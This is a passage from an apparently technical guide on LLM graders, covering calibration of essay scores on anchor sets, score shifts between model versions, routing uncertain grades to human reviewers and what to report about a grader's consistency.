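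The protocol covers more kinds of error than Zhu and Zhang's procedure, which mainly concerns repeatability, but a weak grader can still pass its fixed limits. GPT-4o-mini passes the fifth step on MT-Bench, with a position bias of 0.047, although swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 12.7% of pairs there and 38% on JudgeBench. A better test would be the share of verdicts that change after a swap, compared with the share that change when the grader is rerun without one.

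Temperature zero is also the wrong setting for a pilot if the grader will run at another temperature. Public benchmarks can't replace a sample of the user's own items, particularly for essay scores, where severity matters and the protocol doesn't check it. Norman and colleagues collected all their results within five weeks and say stability over longer periods needs separate study.

### Calibrating on an anchor set

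An anchor set is a fixed set of items with trusted human grades. The simplest way to calibrate a grader is to run it on the anchor set, calculate its average difference from the human grades, and subtract that difference from its later scores.

In a follow-up to the main experiment in *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli tested this on the Portuguese essays. He drew anchor essays at random, calibrated each grader on them, measured its error on 400 other essays, and repeated the process 200 times. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, averaged across the graders.

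| Anchor essays | Error on other essays (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten essays achieve most of the improvement, and a simple formula explains why. Let *s* be the typical disagreement that remains after removing a grader's average difference from the human scores. Estimating that average from *n* essays adds a variance of *s*²/*n*, so the total error is

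*s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

With *s* = 159, the formula gives 167, 162 and 160, which match the measured errors. Even an unlimited anchor set would therefore leave an error of about 159 points, mostly from noise in the human scores and disagreement about which essays are better.

More flexible corrections helped little. With 100 anchors, stretching or compressing the scale as well reduced the error to 154, which isn't clearly better than 160. Matching the full distribution of human scores gave an error of 178, probably because the correction fit chance features of those 100 essays.

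Calibration made a much larger difference at a pass mark of 600. Without it, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Wrongful passes increased because the correction raised every essay's score by about 150 points, even if the essay deserved to fail. Total mistakes fell from 57% to 26% of essays, which is still far too many for an exam. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the graders was fit to make pass/fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

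A constant correction works badly if a grader's severity depends on the quality of the essay. Sunkavalli checked for this on the four English essay sets by sorting the essays by one trained rater's scores and measuring severity against the other rater's, so that noise in the human scores would not be mistaken for a pattern. On two of the sets, all 11 graders were harsher on better essays. There was no such pattern on the third set, and on the fourth it was reversed. An anchor set should therefore cover the whole range of quality, with extra essays near the pass mark.

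The test should also use the same rubric as the real task. When the graders gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the grader.

If all the anchor grades come from one person, the correction can build in that person's severity. *BenGER* cites an experiment in which 23 people graded 15 beginners' law exams, and the highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. The benchmark's own grader had a correlation of 0.76 with human grades on 45 solutions, each reviewed independently by three people who didn't know who or what had written it.

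### When the model version changes

A calibration applies only to the version of the model that produced the scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays:

| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
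| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction in which an update shifts scores isn't predictable even within one model family, since Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. Suppose two years' students write equally well, and the first year's essays average 600 under Sonnet 4.5. If the school switches to Sonnet 4.6 before grading the second year's essays, they will average about 467. Anyone who doesn't know about the switch will see a fall of 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, and may blame the teaching.

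On average, calibrating each version separately on 100 anchor essays removed almost all of this false decline. For any one school, the remaining error would usually be within 13 points in either direction. That is accurate enough to compare large groups, but individual scores would still be unreliable.

To detect a change, a user can regrade the same anchor essays and compare each new score with the old one. This requires no human grades, and because each essay is compared with itself, differences in quality between essays don't affect the result. Sunkavalli's test averaged three runs per essay under each version. With 20 essays, it had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes. Detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays.

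The size of the anchor set should therefore depend on the smallest score change that matters. In Sunkavalli's data, the change in an essay's score had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of models. Even at 47, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7. The test also raised an alarm about 5% of the time when nothing had changed, which would mean two or three false alarms a year with weekly checks. A second check on other essays can usually show whether an alarm is real.

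Monitoring the grader's agreement with human grades is a less efficient alternative. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point change 77% of the time. It also doesn't show whether scores rose or fell, or by how much, which the user needs to know to correct the scores.

All five comparisons were between models with different names, so they show how much scores can change when a provider replaces a model, but not how often models change without notice. During the study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account. He discovered this the next time he ran his fixed set of 12 test essays, because every request failed. It would have been harder to detect a model that still returned scores but graded differently.

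The information a service returns with each grade cannot replace regrading. Some services include a "fingerprint", a code identifying the setup that produced the output. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day, and rankings with the same fingerprint matched no more often (85%) than rankings with different ones (88%). DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but its rankings matched only 88% of the time. Two other providers returned no fingerprint.

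The safest response to a new version of the grading model is to grade everything again. *BenGER* did this when it replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini as its main grader, so no comparison in its final results mixes grades from the two. A school can't easily regrade work after issuing grades, so it should use one version for the whole exam if the provider allows it.

### Sending uncertain grades to people

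Running a grader several times on each answer also shows which grades are uncertain. Many systems accept the grades on which the runs agree and send the others to a person. This catches errors that vary between runs but misses errors the grader repeats on every run.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on judging whether students' science answers met a rubric criterion. Each model gave five verdicts per answer. All five agreed 89.5% of the time, but about 25% of the majority verdicts were wrong. Sending every split vote to a person would cover only about 11% of the answers. Even if the majority was wrong on every split vote, reviewers would see only about two-fifths of the errors, and at least 16% of the unanimous grades would still be wrong.

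Agreement between runs was a poor way to tell right grades from wrong ones. When a right grade was compared with a wrong one, the right grade had the higher agreement only 54% to 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The figure varied with the dataset and the size of the models. Asking the model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10 took one call instead of five and worked somewhat better, at 57% to 64%. Neither method allowed much automation when at most 5% of accepted grades could be wrong. At best, 19.5% of grades could be accepted, and the rest had to go to people.

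In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between runs was only moderately useful on its own, and that adding information from human grades gave better results. They grouped similar student answers and measured how often human graders had given different grades within each group. A statistical model combined this measure with the grader's agreement between runs, its stated confidence, its token probabilities and the length of the answer.

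Without routing, 70.4% of the grades were correct. When the 40% with the lowest confidence went to people, about 90% of the remaining grades were correct. This reduced the share of all answers with errors from 29.6% to about 6%, so people would see roughly four-fifths of the mistakes. The method also needed human grades for 10% of the answers, about 456. These grades probably explain much of the improvement, because they can reveal a doubtful answer even when every run agrees. But they were drawn from the same pool as the rest, so the method might do worse on new questions.

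A grader's probabilities, like repeated runs, can be used to choose which verdicts a person should review, but both methods miss some errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Jev assigned its verdict a probability of at least 90% in 1,155 of 1,500 RewardBench judgments, and only 2.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Sending the other 23% or so to a person would catch 79% of Jev's errors. On the harder JudgeBench, the same rule would send about 61% of items to a person, and 6.5% of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

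*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a grader that looks for evidence and tries again when it is uncertain about a factual answer, and refers the case to a person only if it is still uncertain. The method uses test data to set a confidence threshold that is likely to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. This is more useful than a rule like "accept all unanimous votes", which doesn't control the error rate.

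Errors can be common even when no signal flags them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that monitored an AI agent taking food and drink orders in Southeast Asia. In one batch of 100 rounds, the grader reported no failures, while people who read every transcript found 23 distinct defects. The grader tended to miss problems that depended on the whole conversation, such as what was in the customer's cart. Its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalization, so the rubric was partly at fault. More runs with the same rubric would probably also have reported no failures.

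The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the accepted grades without seeing the machine's grade first. If they find no errors among 100, the true error rate is probably below 3%, and if they find none among 300, it is probably below 1%. These limits, at 95% confidence, apply to the accepted grades as a whole. A small group, such as essays by second-language writers, could still have a high error rate, so it needs its own sample.

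Ofqual's current rule against using AI alone to set a mark appears to exclude any routing system in which no person sees the essays that the grader is sure about. Writing in Tes, an education magazine, Ofqual staff call AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking. For quality assurance, people could mark every essay and use the grader to find marks that need a second look. A grader's mistake would then usually take up some of a marker's time instead of lowering a student's grade.

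There is still a case for human control when a grader performs well on average. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that language models scored Estonian national exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, but it recommends that people remain responsible for the final decisions.

### What to report

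Zhu and Zhang's checklist for reporting an evaluation has 24 items. For a grader's self-consistency, the most important details are these:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name requested and the name returned, and whether the provider fixes the version | A general name can point to a different model later |
| Settings | Prompt, rubric, temperature, reasoning effort, output limit and order of answers | Changing any of them makes a different grader |
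| Runs | Number and source of items, runs per item, how the runs were combined, and how failed outputs were counted | An average of five runs says little about a single call |
| Statistic | The exact version of the coefficient, with raw agreement and the frequency of each label | The same grades can give very different values |
| Dates | When each set of runs took place | Zhu and Zhang's typical match rate ranged from 78% to 82.5% between days |
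| Interval | The confidence interval and the sources of error it covers | An interval for reruns alone leaves out the choice of items and grader |

A report on scores should also give the average difference from human grades on the anchor set and the share of borderline items whose result changed between runs. If nobody measured one of these, Zhu and Zhang advise writing "unmeasured" instead of leaving it out.
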